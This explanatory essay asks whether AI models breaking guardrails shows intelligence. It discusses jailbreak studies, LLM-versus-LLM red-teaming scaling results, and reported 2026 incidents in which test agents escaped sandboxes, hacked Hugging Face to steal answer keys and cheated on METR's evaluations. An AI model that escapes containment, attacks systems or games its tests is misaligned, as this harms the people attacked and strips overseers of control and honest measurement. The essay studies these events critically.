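# Does breaking guardrails show that a language model is intelligent?

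## What "breaking guardrails" means, and what people conclude from it

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by repeatedly predicting what should come next, using patterns it learned from an enormous body of writing. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. A model trained only on this writing will continue almost any text, including a request for help with fraud or a weapon. Developers therefore add guardrails, a loose term for anything meant to keep a model within limits.

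Guardrails can be built into the model or placed around it. Safety training is further training that changes the model itself by rewarding acceptable answers and penalising the rest. Its most visible result is the refusal, where the model declines a request. Filters are separate programs that check the model's input or output and block what looks dangerous. Instructions are ordinary sentences that the developer puts before the user's text, saying what the model may do. Technical barriers matter mostly for agents, which are models running in a loop with tools that let them take actions, such as searching files or running code, as well as write text. Testers usually put agents in a sandbox, an isolated computer environment meant to keep those actions from affecting anything outside it.

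Circumvention means getting past any of these, whoever does it and by whatever means. Some people take a successful circumvention as a sign that a model is smart or creative. Others attribute it to a separate skill, to what the model is inclined to do, or just to a badly built barrier. The disagreement comes partly from the word "intelligence", which is usually measured by a proxy, general capability, which is what a model's scores on many different tests have in common. Probably a larger reason is that people often have different events in mind.

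### Three events with one name

Strictly, a jailbreak is an input that gets a model to do what its safeguards exist to prevent, but people also use the word more broadly. In 2026, China's security ministry used the Chinese term, 越狱 (literally "prison break"), for an agent that got out of a test environment, in a text that Sinocism published in English translation. English speakers use "breaking guardrails" in a similarly broad way.

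In the most familiar case, jailbreaking, a model refuses a request and the user gets the answer by presenting the same request as fiction. Any cleverness belongs to the user, since the model has only failed to keep refusing. Even the user may not need to be very clever. *Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* covers more than two million real conversations, some from jailbreaking communities and some from general-purpose chatbots. It scores the texts on measures such as variety of vocabulary, compressibility, and the mental load on a reader, and finds that jailbreak attempts are not significantly more complex than normal conversation. This is evidence against the idea that jailbreakers write very elaborate prompts, but a short, plain trick can still be ingenious. The study also can't separate the people who invent tricks from the many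 who copy them.

A model can also be the attacker. For example, a researcher might assign one chatbot to keep talking to another until the second gives a forbidden answer. Any cleverness in the attack should be credited to the attacking model, and partly to the researcher who set its goal, wrote its instructions and decided how many tries it would get. The attacking model may be obeying its own instructions throughout, because the guardrail it breaks is the other model's.

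Finally, an agent can get round limits on itself without an outside attacker. For example, it may fail to solve a test and then look for the answer key, although its instructions forbid that. Researchers call this reward hacking, which means scoring well in a way the task's designers did not intend. Axios' *AI's alarming new skill* reports that every model the UK government's AI Security Institute examined on its cybersecurity tasks tried to cheat at least some of the time. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol tried in 12.6% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview in 7.8%. These rates count attempts, so they measure a model's inclination to do something unasked. They are weak evidence of its ability, since a clumsy model could have the highest rate.

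Whether an escape shows that an agent is clever depends heavily on the barrier. An agent that finds a flaw nobody knew about has done something difficult. But TechRadar's *Why are so many AI models going 'rogue'?* describes 2026 incidents in which models from Anthropic and Meta attacked real companies from test environments that operators had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Getting onto the internet from there took no cleverness, though the later attacks may have taken skill.

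### The argument of summer 2026

In July 2026, according to the programmer Simon Willison (2026), models that OpenAI was testing escaped their sandbox and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets, to steal the answers to the test. Much of what people now say about guardrails and intelligence stems from that event.

Eric Wallace, a technical lead on OpenAI's alignment team (the group that works on getting models to do what people intend), told a cybersecurity conference the following month that it was "the most qualitatively interesting example of AI capabilities that I've ever seen", according to Gizmodo's *How Groupthink, Altruism, and Peer Pressure Led OpenAI Models to Hack Hugging Face*. Wallace also used the stronger word "intelligence". SC Media's *OpenAI reveals agents planned ‘collective attacks’ via secret ‘message board’* (2026) reports that at Black Hat,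 a security conference in Las Vegas, he described a "Cambrian explosion in intelligence" once many agents began leaving notes for one another. He was therefore attributing intelligence at least partly to a group, and it doesn't follow that any single model in it had become smarter.

Wallace's colleague Michael Dalton made a related argument in the same talk (Cybersecurity Dive, 2026). He said that "every increase in intelligence favors the attacker" unless the industry makes improvements in model intelligence help defenders more than attackers. This implies that smarter models will be better at breaking in. It doesn't imply the converse, that whatever breaks in must be smart, which people rely on when they read an escape as proof of intelligence.

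Others did draw that conclusion, or came close. In Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models…* (2026), Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, said that the model "outsmarted its creators" and pointed to its use of a vulnerability nobody had found before. Luta Security, a security firm, compared such models to the "world's cleverest octopus escape artists". Newport's *Did OpenAI's New Model Go Rogue?* collected several headlines in the same vein, including the Wall Street Journal's phrase "the stuff of cybersecurity nightmares", and an Axios headline called breaking out of the test lab an "alarming new skill". The Axios article is more careful than its headline, and notes that OpenAI had deliberately turned down the models' cyber safeguards for the test, which made them far more capable hackers than the versions the public can use. The guardrail the models defeated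 was therefore the sandbox, not their safety training or a working filter.

Ilia Kolochenko, founder of the security company ImmuniWeb, told TechRadar that cheating and breaking the law instead of doing the task is "certainly not an indicator of intelligence". He was commenting on Anthropic's disclosure of its own incidents, though people have attached the quote to the Hugging Face break-in, which it fits less well. He also argued that new models are "getting dumber" because developers are running short of good training data. That argument is weak, because he gave no measurement and the same article reports that OpenAI's models performed better than expected and that such systems do in hours what takes a human team days or weeks. His narrower point still holds, since a model that takes the answer key has not shown that it could have solved the problem. However, he does not consider that the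 model may have shown some other skill in getting the key.

Most of the sceptics, unlike Kolochenko, said the event was mainly about the barrier. Marius Horatau (2026), writing as a security engineer in *The Hugging Face Incident Is Not an AI Story*, called it an operational failure "rather than an AI capability result", because OpenAI had isolated the agents from one another but given all of them access to one shared component with a network connection. Bitdefender, which sells security software, also held OpenAI responsible for failing to isolate its test system. Dan Guido of the security firm Trail of Bits said in The Next Web's *The AI that hacked Hugging Face keeps looking less like a mastermind* that the hard part for defenders used to be recognising a sophisticated attack, and now may be "pulling the real attack out of the noise". His remark is about detection and bears on the models'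 ability only indirectly, by implying that they achieved through volume what would once have required finesse.

The sharpest version of the barrier argument belongs to the security researcher Thomas Ptacek, whom Willison (2026) quoted the day after OpenAI's admission. Ptacek believed that an openly downloadable model from 2025, given software purpose-built for break-in testing, could manage this kind of escape in most networks, and that people were surprised only because they assumed OpenAI's sandboxes were sounder. If he is right, the inference to intelligence mostly collapses, and it's easy to see why. An escape should shift anyone's estimate of a model only as far as capable models are likelier to escape than mediocre ones:

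odds that the model is highly capable, after the escape = odds before × P(escape | highly capable) ÷ P(escape | mediocre)

If the barrier is flimsy, both probabilities are high and their ratio is close to one, so an escape is almost no evidence of intelligence. If the barrier stops every mediocre model, the ratio is large and an escape is strong evidence. Ptacek stated a belief but did not test it, and the previously unknown vulnerability that Wildeford stressed is evidence against it. Running older models in the same sandbox could settle the disagreement.

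Some people credited the models with a real ability but did not call it cleverness. Kyle Ryan of the security startup Pensar told reporters that the impressive things were "autonomy and endurance", and called the break-in "more of a defensive failure than exceptionally good offense", in remarks that The Next Web repeated. SANS Internet Storm Center's *When the "Autonomous Attacker" Is Your Own AI Model* described the operator's speed and autonomy as new, but not its techniques. Whether endurance counts towards intelligence depends partly on how intelligence is defined. Few would call a person brilliant for trying every door in a street, but an agent that keeps a long plan together for days while most of its steps fail is doing something that earlier models could not.

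Others were more interested in the fact that the models broke out at all. Jeffrey Ladish of Palisade Research, which evaluates new models, said in ChinaTechNews.com's *When the sandbox isn’t safe* (2026) that the models "understood that OpenAI did not want them to break out" but did so anyway. Justin Cappos, a professor at New York University, explained in NYU Tandon's *What Went Wrong* that models will pursue a goal by any available means unless their training specifically teaches them otherwise. Both claims are about what models are inclined to do. A highly intelligent model with a strong aversion to leaving its sandbox would stay inside, and observers could not tell from this how intelligent it was.

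These readings are compatible. Bruce Schneier called the event a major security failure in *The OpenAI Hack Shows the Genie Is Out of the Bottle* (2026) and "really impressive cyberoffense work" in *Detailed Timeline of OpenAI's Cyberattack on Hugging Face* (2026). Alex Mallen of Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, objected mainly to the emphasis. He told Gizmodo that people treat the episode too much as a demonstration of capabilities and too little as one of "our current failure to control AIs".

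Most of these speakers have a commercial interest in what they say. Wallace and Dalton work for OpenAI, which sells access to its models and benefits from stories about how capable they are, even embarrassing ones. Kolochenko, Guido, Ryan, Bitdefender and Luta Security all make their living from security, and leaky barriers are good for their business. Mallen has no model to sell, though his organisation does research on control. Statements that go against a speaker's interest probably deserve the most weight, and Dalton made one that concedes a good part of the sceptics' case. In a talk reported by Cybersecurity Dive, he said that agents remain "bounded by the privileges they can obtain", so old measures such as splitting up networks and restricting access matter as much as ever.

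### Jailbreaking as a leaderboard

By August 2026 the incidents had started to look like a series. That month the Chinese technology outlet 爱范儿 (ifanr) published *大模型开始卷越狱了* (2026), roughly "Large models start competing at jailbreaking", an essay on how the incidents were changing the way people compare models. It lists escapes by models from OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and the Chinese developer of Kimi K3, and remarks drily that Google's Gemini, apparently the safest of them, was also the one falling behind.

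The essay's argument is about incentives. Scores on the traditional tests have bunched together at the top, and ordinary users cannot feel the difference between 92.7% and 94.1%, whereas a model doing something it was supposed to refuse is dramatic and needs no explanation. A successful jailbreak also makes the research team, the attacking model and even, indirectly, the model under attack look strong. As a result, people treat what should count as a safety defect as a display of power. The essay contrasts this with ordinary software, noting that nobody takes a serious security hole in Chrome or the iPhone as a sign that the product is clever.

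The browser comparison fits a model that somebody else has jailbroken, because the model, like the browser, is the thing with the vulnerability. It fits an agent that escapes a sandbox much less well. In that case the sandbox corresponds to the browser, and the agent corresponds to the person who found the vulnerability, whom security professionals do call skilled. The essay partly concedes this when it notes that a loss of control and a gain in planning, reasoning and tool use can look very similar from outside. But it uses 越狱 ("jailbreak") for all of these events, which makes the comparison seem to apply more widely than it does.

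The essay's list is misleading because it ranks different kinds of events together. In April 2026, a researcher at Anthropic got an email from Claude Mythos saying it had escaped. According to 爱范儿, the researcher had told the model to escape and make contact, so the email was evidence of ability, not of disobedience. Kimi K3 escaped its sandbox during a test by the American startup Frontier Security, but then attacked nobody because the answers it was looking for were easy to find on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The startup concluded that Kimi lacked internal safeguards. When OpenAI's and Anthropic's models escaped, the popular reading was that no safeguard could hold them. The contrast between these two verdicts is the essay's best evidence that people's interpretations of an escape depend partly on reputation.

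A leaderboard would be a poor measure even if it were scored honestly. Results depend on the model's instructions, its safety policy, the tools it may use, how much text it can take in at once, the attacker's budget, the number of rounds, and any extra protection in the finished product. Changing any of these may change the ranking even if the underlying models stay the same. According to the essay, people will also game the measure once it attracts enough attention. Developers will harden their models against the attacks that testers are known to use, and attackers will look for increasingly extreme and accidental cases, so the scores will look good without giving anyone a better idea of how safe the models are.

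Some commentators have raised the possibility that the companies staged these events or exploited them as advertising. Kolochenko called Anthropic's disclosure an "unimpressive marketing move", and Willison (2026) linked to a commentary by Martin Alderson whose title asks whether the Hugging Face attack was the first known runaway agent "or a very bad marketing stunt". Staging seems very unlikely in OpenAI's case. Few firms would choose to let the victim break the news, and Hugging Face published its account of the attack on 16 July without knowing who was behind it. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's researchers learned what their models had done only afterwards. The company then paused training, according to its chief executive, Sam Altman. It is more plausible that OpenAI made use of the event once it was public. Schneier wrote that the company turned a security failure into "a PR opportunity",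 but added that the implications were real.

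## General capability, and what would make circumvention a separate skill

Few of the people who argued over the Hugging Face break-in said what they meant by intelligence, but the same escape can be strong evidence of intelligence under one definition and very weak evidence under another.

### Two definitions of intelligence

Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, wanted a definition of intelligence that would fit any machine, however unlike a human. They had collected more than 70 existing definitions, according to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), and condensed what these had in common into one sentence: "Intelligence measures an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments".

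They then turned the sentence into mathematics. An agent takes an action, and its environment returns an observation and a number, the reward, which indicates how good the agent's situation is. The agent's goal is to collect as much reward as it can. Let V be the total reward that an agent can expect in a given environment, on a scale from 0 to 1. The agent's intelligence is a weighted sum of V over all computable environments:

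intelligence = sum over environments of 2^(−K) × V

Here K is the length in bits of the shortest program that would generate the environment, so each extra bit of complexity halves an environment's weight. Nobody can compute K in general, so real tests can only approximate the formula. One sandbox is one environment among infinitely many, and an agent that could escape it but do nothing else would score close to zero. Under this definition, an escape matters mainly as evidence of how the agent would perform in other environments.

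*On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), by the AI researcher François Chollet, defines intelligence as how efficiently a system turns what it started with and what it has experienced into new skills. Chollet rejects performance as the measure because skill is "merely the output of the process of intelligence". By this definition, if two agents escape from the same sandbox, and one had practised on thousands of similar break-ins during training, the other is more intelligent. Outsiders usually can't apply this test to a commercial model because they don't know what was in its training data.

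Both definitions take into account how quickly an agent adapts. Legg and Hutter also wrote that solving a hard problem immediately reflects experience rather than intelligence, and that trying a vast number of possible solutions might eventually work without much intelligence.

*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that definitions based on performance can be so loose that existing systems pass trivially. It also warns that Chollet's approach may be too narrow. In practice, that approach relies on the ARC-AGI benchmarks, a family of abstract puzzles that are easy for people and hard to solve by memorisation, and a test built around one class of puzzle may only measure aptitude for that class. Treating an escape as an intelligence test has the same problem, because an escape is a single, rather peculiar task.

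### The general factor

Nobody can measure either kind of intelligence directly, so researchers mostly use general capability instead. They borrowed the idea from psychology. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, with an average correlation between tests of about 0.45 to 0.50. Psychologists explain this with a general factor, which accounts for 40 to 50% of the variation in people's test scores.

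Ilić and Gignac (2023), in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models*, looked for the same pattern in language models. They removed near-duplicates from a set of 3,862 models on Hugging Face, which left 591. They then correlated the models' scores on every pair of 12 tests, which covered areas including school mathematics, law, history and common sense. All the correlations were positive, and the average was 0.73.

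The next step is to find a hidden score, one number per model, that reproduces those correlations as closely as possible. Each test's correlation with the hidden score is its loading, and the square of the loading is the share of that test's variation that the hidden score explains. One set of mathematics questions had a loading of 0.96, so the hidden score explained about 92% of the differences between models on it. The squared loadings of the 12 tests average 0.656, so the hidden score, or general factor, explains 65.6% of all the variation, well above the human figure.

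The analysis behind this number was not straightforward. Ilić and Gignac planned a model with four narrower abilities under the general one, but it gave no interpretable result. A single factor also fitted poorly. They settled on a general factor plus a weaker one for knowledge and reading, with allowances for three pairs of very similar tests, such as the two history tests, which correlated at 0.97. None of the tests covered spatial reasoning. Ilić and Gignac accept that a narrow set of tests may have inflated the original number. They avoid calling the factor intelligence because the models may just have acquired a lot of knowledge, which is close to Chollet's complaint about skill.

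Other researchers get different percentages from different tests and models. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws*, found that one dimension explained nearly 80% of the variation in scores on a set of standard benchmarks. The research group Epoch AI, in *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness*, studied newer and more varied benchmarks using principal component analysis, which builds weighted sums of the scores that capture as much of the variation as possible. The first of these sums, or components, captured about half. All its weights were positive, as one would expect if it represents general capability.

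The second component was only borderline significant. Models scored high on it if they were good at agentic tasks, such as operating a computer, and relatively bad at vision and very hard mathematics. The top five models were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. Escaping from a sandbox is also an agentic task, so the ability to do it may depend partly on this component as well as on general capability, though Epoch AI did not test this.

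Epoch AI describes two possible reasons why one dimension explains so much. In a "deep" world, a single ability underlies success at tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who improves it improves everything. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are unrelated, but scores rise together because customers want all of them and developers work on all of them. Benchmark scores look about the same in both worlds. The difference matters a great deal for circumvention, because in a contingent world a developer could train a model to be excellent at circumvention and mediocre at everything else. Epoch AI considers the Claude component some evidence for the contingent world, but not very strong evidence.

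Correlations between skills can also mislead. Epoch AI found a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks, and 0.68 for benchmarks from different categories. But it cautions that correlations are higher when the data span a long period, because models that are years apart differ on almost any task. A study that compared chatbots from 2023 with agents from 2026 would find that skill at circumvention correlated with practically everything. Comparing models from the same few months would be a much better test of whether circumvention is a separate skill.

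Finally, the proxy leaves out some of what people mean by intelligence. Most benchmarks consist of problems whose answers a program can check. In November 2026 the nonprofit METR, which measures what AI models can do, published an update that included tasks requiring judgment (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR's staff found none of the AI-designed evaluations useful, and models did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. It is very easy to check whether an agent has got out of a sandbox, so circumvention might correlate closely with benchmark scores and still be a poor guide to judgment.

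### From a broken guardrail to general capability

With general capability standing in for intelligence, the popular inference looks roughly like this:

1. A guardrail is an obstacle.
2. Getting past it takes reasoning or insight.
3. Reasoning and insight are general abilities, which help with many other tasks.
4. So a model that gets past a guardrail is probably high in general capability.

Sometimes there is no real obstacle, as with the test environments that operators had left connected to the internet.

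Sometimes reasoning did get past an obstacle, but the reasoning was not the model's own, as when a person jailbreaks a chatbot. The same is true to a lesser degree when a researcher gives an attacking model a list of proven tactics, or when a model repeats a trick from its training data.

Blind search can also replace insight. If each attempt succeeds with probability p, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is

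1 − (1 − p)^n

An agent that guesses blindly, with a 1% chance of success per attempt, has a 63% chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and an over 99% chance in 500. An attack success rate therefore means little without the number of attempts. But agents often don't guess blindly. One that reads the error message after each failure and changes its approach is doing some reasoning and should need fewer attempts, so the number of attempts is usually better evidence of reasoning than eventual success.

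The claim that the relevant abilities are general may also be wrong. As in Epoch AI's contingent world, reasoning that developers have trained into a model with thousands of security exercises might not carry over to law or chemistry.

Inclination can also spoil a comparison between models, even if everything in the argument is true. Ability, which researchers usually call capability, is what a model can do when it tries. Inclination, or propensity, is how readily it does the thing unasked. A model that does not escape may have been unable to, or it may never have tried. To measure ability, a tester should tell the model to break out and make sure that it is really trying. To measure inclination, the tester should give the model an unrelated task and a forbidden exit so easy that any model could use it.

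All these failures affect the likelihood ratio, the factor by which an escape multiplies the odds that a model is highly capable. Suppose a fifth of models are highly capable and the rest are mediocre, so the odds start at 1 to 4. The table uses invented numbers to show how much the circumstances matter.

| Circumstances | Escape if highly capable | Escape if mediocre | Likelihood ratio | Chance the escaped model is highly capable |
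|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sound barrier, one attempt each | 30% | 2% | 15 | 79% |
| Barrier half open | 90% | 75% | 1.2 | 23% |
| A person supplies the method | 95% | 85% | 1.1 | 22% |
| Sound barrier, 100 independent attempts each | almost 100% | 87% | 1.15 | 22% |
| Sound barrier, capable model tries in 5% of runs and mediocre one in 50% | 1.5% | 1% | 1.5 | 27% |

If a model escapes through a barrier that is sound, on a single attempt, the probability rises from 20% to 79%. In the other cases, an escape hardly changes the probability, even though the headline ("AI escapes sandbox") would be the same.

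Inclination can also raise the ratio. Suppose the barrier is half open, and this time the capable model tries to leave in half of its runs and the mediocre one in only 5%. The probabilities of escape become 45% and 3.75%, a ratio of 12. The escape is then strong evidence of capability, even though getting out was easy. But this evidence is fragile, because if a developer trains the next capable model to stay inside, the connection disappears without the model being any less capable.

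Staying inside the barrier is generally weak evidence that a model is not highly capable. When the barrier is sound and each model makes one attempt, failing to get out lowers the probability that a model is highly capable from 20% to about 15%. If capable models rarely try to get out, the probability barely falls.

### What a separate skill would look like

A single escape, however impressive, can't show whether circumvention is a separate skill. Researchers would need to score a range of models on both circumvention and general capability. A weak correlation between the two would be evidence for a separate skill. So would models that are strong in one and weak in the other, ideally with some models strong only in circumvention and others strong only in general capability. If some very capable models are bad at circumvention but no mediocre model is good at it, then general capability is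 probably necessary for circumvention but not sufficient.

People tend to read too much into a high correlation. If the correlation between general capability and circumvention were 0.85, general capability would account for 72% of the variation in circumvention (0.85 squared). Predictions for individual models would still be fairly rough, with a typical error 53% as large as it would be without knowing their general capability. If both scores follow a bell curve, the more capable model would be worse at circumvention in about 18% of randomly chosen pairs.

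The remaining 28% probably doesn't amount to a separate skill by itself. In Ilić and Gignac's data, the average test had a loading of 0.81 on the general factor, which leaves about a third of its variation unexplained. By that standard, a correlation of 0.85 would make circumvention a fairly ordinary benchmark.

Some of the remainder would also be noise. Suppose that scores from two runs of the same circumvention test correlate at 0.80, and that the general score has a reliability of 0.97, the median for the tests that Ilić and Gignac used. The highest expected correlation between the circumvention and general scores is then the square root of 0.80 × 0.97, or 0.88. An observed 0.85 would be close to that ceiling, and after correcting for noise, only about 7% of the variation would be unexplained.

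If the same models kept doing better than their general capability predicts on several kinds of guardrail, that would be much better evidence, and it would be reasonable to credit them with a separate skill. But they might do so on only one kind, in which case circumvention would be a label for several skills with similar results. Talking a chatbot out of a refusal seems to depend on persuasion, whereas escaping from a sandbox depends on knowledge of software, and there is no obvious reason why a model good at the first should be good at the second.

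A model's willingness to attack can also distort these correlations. A very capable model that refuses to attack anything scores zero on circumvention, and a careless analyst would take this as evidence that circumvention is unrelated to general capability. Epoch AI recommends a similar experiment for its own question, in which researchers find a benchmark that measures something unusual and check whether it correlates with general capability. It points out that nobody outside the companies that develop the models knows what counts as unusual for a model. That applies to circumvention too, since developers may train their models on security tasks without announcing it.

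### Are the rules part of the goal?

So far, getting past a guardrail has counted as a success of some kind, but whether it is one depends on whose goal we use to judge it. A student who steals the answer sheet has failed by the examiner's goal, even with every answer right. If the theft was ingenious, we can still say that the student may be a brilliant thief, because we are then judging the theft by the student's own goal.

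Legg and Hutter's definition leaves open which goal applies in a case like this, because the environment defines the goal through its rewards. An agent that copies the answer key achieves its goal if the test rewards correct answers regardless of method, but fails if the test deducts reward for forbidden methods. The designers' intentions matter only if the reward reflects them. The US standards agency NIST likewise says that developers have to design training tasks carefully to prevent reward hacking.

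METR had to make this choice with real data when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol before release. METR's main measure is the 50% time horizon, and *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains how it is calculated. METR first estimates how long each of more than a hundred software tasks takes a human expert, mostly by paying people to do them. The model attempts each task six times. METR then fits a curve that predicts the model's chance of success from the human time. The horizon is the task length at which that chance is 50%. A two-hour horizon therefore means that the model should succeed about half the time on tasks that take an expert two hours, not that the model works for two hours.

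METR checks the runs for cheating before it fits the curve. Language models and keyword searches flag suspicious runs, people look for more by hand, and several reviewers decide how to score them. METR (2026) counts it as cheating when a model improves its result by exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. Sol did this more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic agent software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that spelled out the expected answer. METR's usual practice is to mark such runs as failures, but this time it published the estimate under three conventions:

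| Treatment of runs with cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | about 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | more than 270 hours | not given |

So whether rules count as part of the goal changes the result by a factor of more than 20. An estimate of 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and below Claude Mythos, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*. An estimate of 270 hours would have put it far ahead of both.

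METR doesn't consider any of the three figures robust. Counting cheating as failure probably understates Sol's ability, because it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if it had been unable to cheat. Discarding the runs with cheating left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that matter most for the estimate, which is why the interval is so wide.

The highest figure is the least meaningful. The human times are for doing the task properly. An agent might find the answer in minutes to a task that takes an expert several weeks, so a model that copies the answer has not done weeks of work. The figure also does not measure how hard the cheating was, because METR never timed people trying to cheat. METR also considers its tasks unreliable for measuring horizons above 16 hours.

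METR judged Sol's capability from other benchmark scores, which OpenAI had supplied, and from the long-term trend. It concluded that the model was not significantly beyond the state of the art in software and research. METR thus used general capability to interpret the cheating, which is the reverse of treating an escape as proof of intelligence, as people do. OpenAI's lawyers and communications staff had to approve the post, but METR says it did not change any conclusions because of their review.

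The scoring rule can also make cheating and capability look related when they aren't. If cheating counts as failure, models that cheat often get lower capability scores, so cheating looks like a sign of a weak model. Counting it as success has the opposite effect. To find out how the two are related, researchers have to measure capability on tasks where cheating is impossible, or at least where no model does it.

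METR also separates what Sol could do from what it was inclined to do. It says its testing focused on capabilities, and it lists cheating and concealing misbehaviour as undesirable propensities. It adds that the observed rate of cheating can depend on the prompts and the exact wording of the task, so even Sol's inclination to cheat is not a fixed trait.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom made a general version of this distinction in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). His orthogonality thesis holds that more or less any level of intelligence could in principle go with more or less any final goal. By intelligence he means roughly skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends. If the thesis is true, a model of more or less any intelligence could have the goal of staying within its limits or of escaping them.

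One objection to the thesis is that a truly intelligent agent would see that some goals are wrong and drop them. Bostrom replies that an agent could be excellent at choosing means to its ends and still lack whatever faculty makes moral reasons persuasive. Someone who counts that faculty as part of intelligence can reject the thesis, but must then also call a model less intelligent whenever it cheats for bad reasons, however skillfully it cheats.

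The thesis is about which agents are possible, not which ones companies build. Training shapes abilities and inclinations at the same time. A developer that rewards models for finishing hard tasks without checking how they finished them could easily produce models that become more capable and more willing to break rules together. Among those models, rule-breaking would be evidence of capability, but only while the developer kept training them that way.

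## Jailbreaking other models

Studies in which models jailbreak other models have come closest to scoring many models on both how well they break guardrails and how capable they are in general. Researchers can repeat an attack on the same target and change only the attacking model.

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025) had language models try to jailbreak other models on a large scale in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*. (Red-teaming means attacking a system to find its weaknesses.) The first version, titled *Capability-Based Scaling Laws for LLM Red-Teaming* (2025), covered two attacks and more than 500 attacker-target pairs. The February 2026 revision covers four attacks and more than 600 pairs.

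### More capable models are better attackers

The 22 attackers came from five families of openly downloadable models, including Meta's Llama and Alibaba's Qwen2.5. The targets included models from the same families and closed reasoning models from Google and OpenAI. For each of 50 forbidden requests from HarmBench, a standard collection, the attacker received the request, instructions for an attack that imitates human testers, and examples that people had prepared. It wrote a message, received the target's reply and a grade for it, and tried again, up to 25 times. A judge that had no part in the attack then checked the replies. The attack success rate is the share of the 50 requests for which the judge counted at least one reply as a forbidden answer.

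Most models with safety training refuse to help attack another model, so Panfilov and colleagues trained every attacker further to remove its refusals. They measured each attacker's general capability after this training, in case the training had changed it. This separates ability from willingness, at least for the attacker. The results therefore describe models with their safeguards removed, not the versions that companies offer to the public.

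The study measured general capability with MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice exam in subjects from law to physics. An attacker's success rate, averaged over all targets, rose almost linearly with its exam score. The revised paper gives the rank correlation between the two as above 0.88 in one place and above 0.84 in another. The first version has 0.84 in both places, so the lower number is probably left over from it and 0.88 is the result for the enlarged study. The difference hardly matters, because with only 22 attackers, a correlation of 0.88 has a 95% confidence interval of very roughly 0.7 to 0.95.

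A correlation this high would make jailbreaking a fairly ordinary benchmark compared with the tests that Ilić and Gignac analysed. This evidence suggests that a model's skill at jailbreaking other models mostly reflects its general ability.

Two facts about the attackers make the number somewhat weaker evidence. They range from a Llama model with one billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to far larger models, and were released between 2023 and late 2024, so Epoch AI's warning about correlations over long periods applies. Models from one family also share training data and methods, so the 22 attackers are not 22 independent cases.

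The experiment also tests only part of what people mean by skill at jailbreaking. The attackers used methods that humans had invented, so the study measures how well a model applies and adapts a known attack. A model might do that very well and never invent an attack.

### The gap between attacker and target

An attacker's own capability is only half of the story, because the same attacker does much worse against a more capable target. Panfilov and colleagues put attacker and target on one scale by converting each exam score into log-odds, the natural logarithm of the chance of a right answer divided by the chance of a wrong one. If a is the attacker's score and t the target's, both as fractions, then

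gap = ln(a / (1 − a)) − ln(t / (1 − t))

A positive gap means that the attacker is more capable. For each target they then fitted a straight line that predicts the log-odds of success, s, from the gap:

ln(s / (1 − s)) = α + β × gap

Here α depends mostly on how well protected the target is, and β on how quickly success changes with the gap. Converting the log-odds back into percentages turns the straight line into an S-shaped curve, or sigmoid.

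Suppose a target scores 70% on the exam, and its line has α = 0.5 and β = 1. (These values are invented to keep the arithmetic easy.) The curve then gives:

| Attacker's exam score | Gap | Predicted attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | −2.23 | 15% |
| 40% | −1.25 | 32% |
| 62% | −0.36 | 54% |
| 85% | +0.89 | 80% |

With β = 1, doubling the attacker's odds of getting an exam question right also doubles its odds of jailbreaking the target. If the target had better safety training, α would be lower and every attacker would do worse. At α = −1.5, the attacker that scored 62% on the exam would succeed on 14% of requests instead of 54%.

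The curve also shows how much we can infer about an attacker from a success. Against the target in the table, the 85% attacker is 2.5 times as likely to succeed as the 40% attacker, so a single success multiplies the odds that the attacker is the more capable one by 2.5. With α = −1.5, the multiplier is almost 6. Breaking a well-defended target is therefore better evidence of capability than breaking a weak one, much as escaping a sound sandbox is better evidence than escaping a leaky one.

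In the real data, the strongest attacker scored about 62% on the exam. Panfilov and colleagues found that the best result any attacker achieved against a target declined gradually as the target's score approached 62%, and quickly above that. The success rate never exceeded 20% when the gap was below −3.5. A gap of −3.5 corresponds roughly to an attacker that scores 15% facing a target that scores 85%.

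The sigmoid accounts for 80% of the variation between targets, but only when the three earliest Llama models are excluded. Those models resisted attackers much more capable than themselves. Panfilov and colleagues conclude that the exam is a poor proxy for these models' defences, and think heavy safety training is the likely reason. Excluding them is reasonable, but their results show that a target can be hard to jailbreak without being very capable. More capable targets may be harder to jailbreak partly because they are better at working out what a user intends, and partly because their developers spent more on safety training. The study can't fully separate these explanations. However, a curve fitted only to Qwen2.5 targets predicted the results for the closed reasoning models fairly well, although those models came from other companies and were more capable than every attacker.

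Panfilov and colleagues also used the curve to forecast how human attackers will fare. They treated a human as an attacker with an exam score of 89.8% and predicted that human success will keep declining as models improve. This forecast is less reliable than the rest because it assumes that a person is about as good at jailbreaking as a model with the same exam score. They note that people have discovered attacks that automated methods miss. The exam also leaves little room to measure models far above the human score. A model would have to score 99.7% for the gap to reach −3.5 against such a human, and a few faulty questions would make that impossible.

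### Persuasion as part of general capability

Scores on the exam's social-science sections, including psychology, predicted attack success better than scores on science and mathematics did. Panfilov and colleagues take this as a reason for developers to measure and control how persuasive and manipulative their models are. The result fits the attacks they studied, in which the attacker has to persuade the target to comply. If they are right, skill at jailbreaking is related to the general factor but depends especially on persuasive skill, which is part of that factor.

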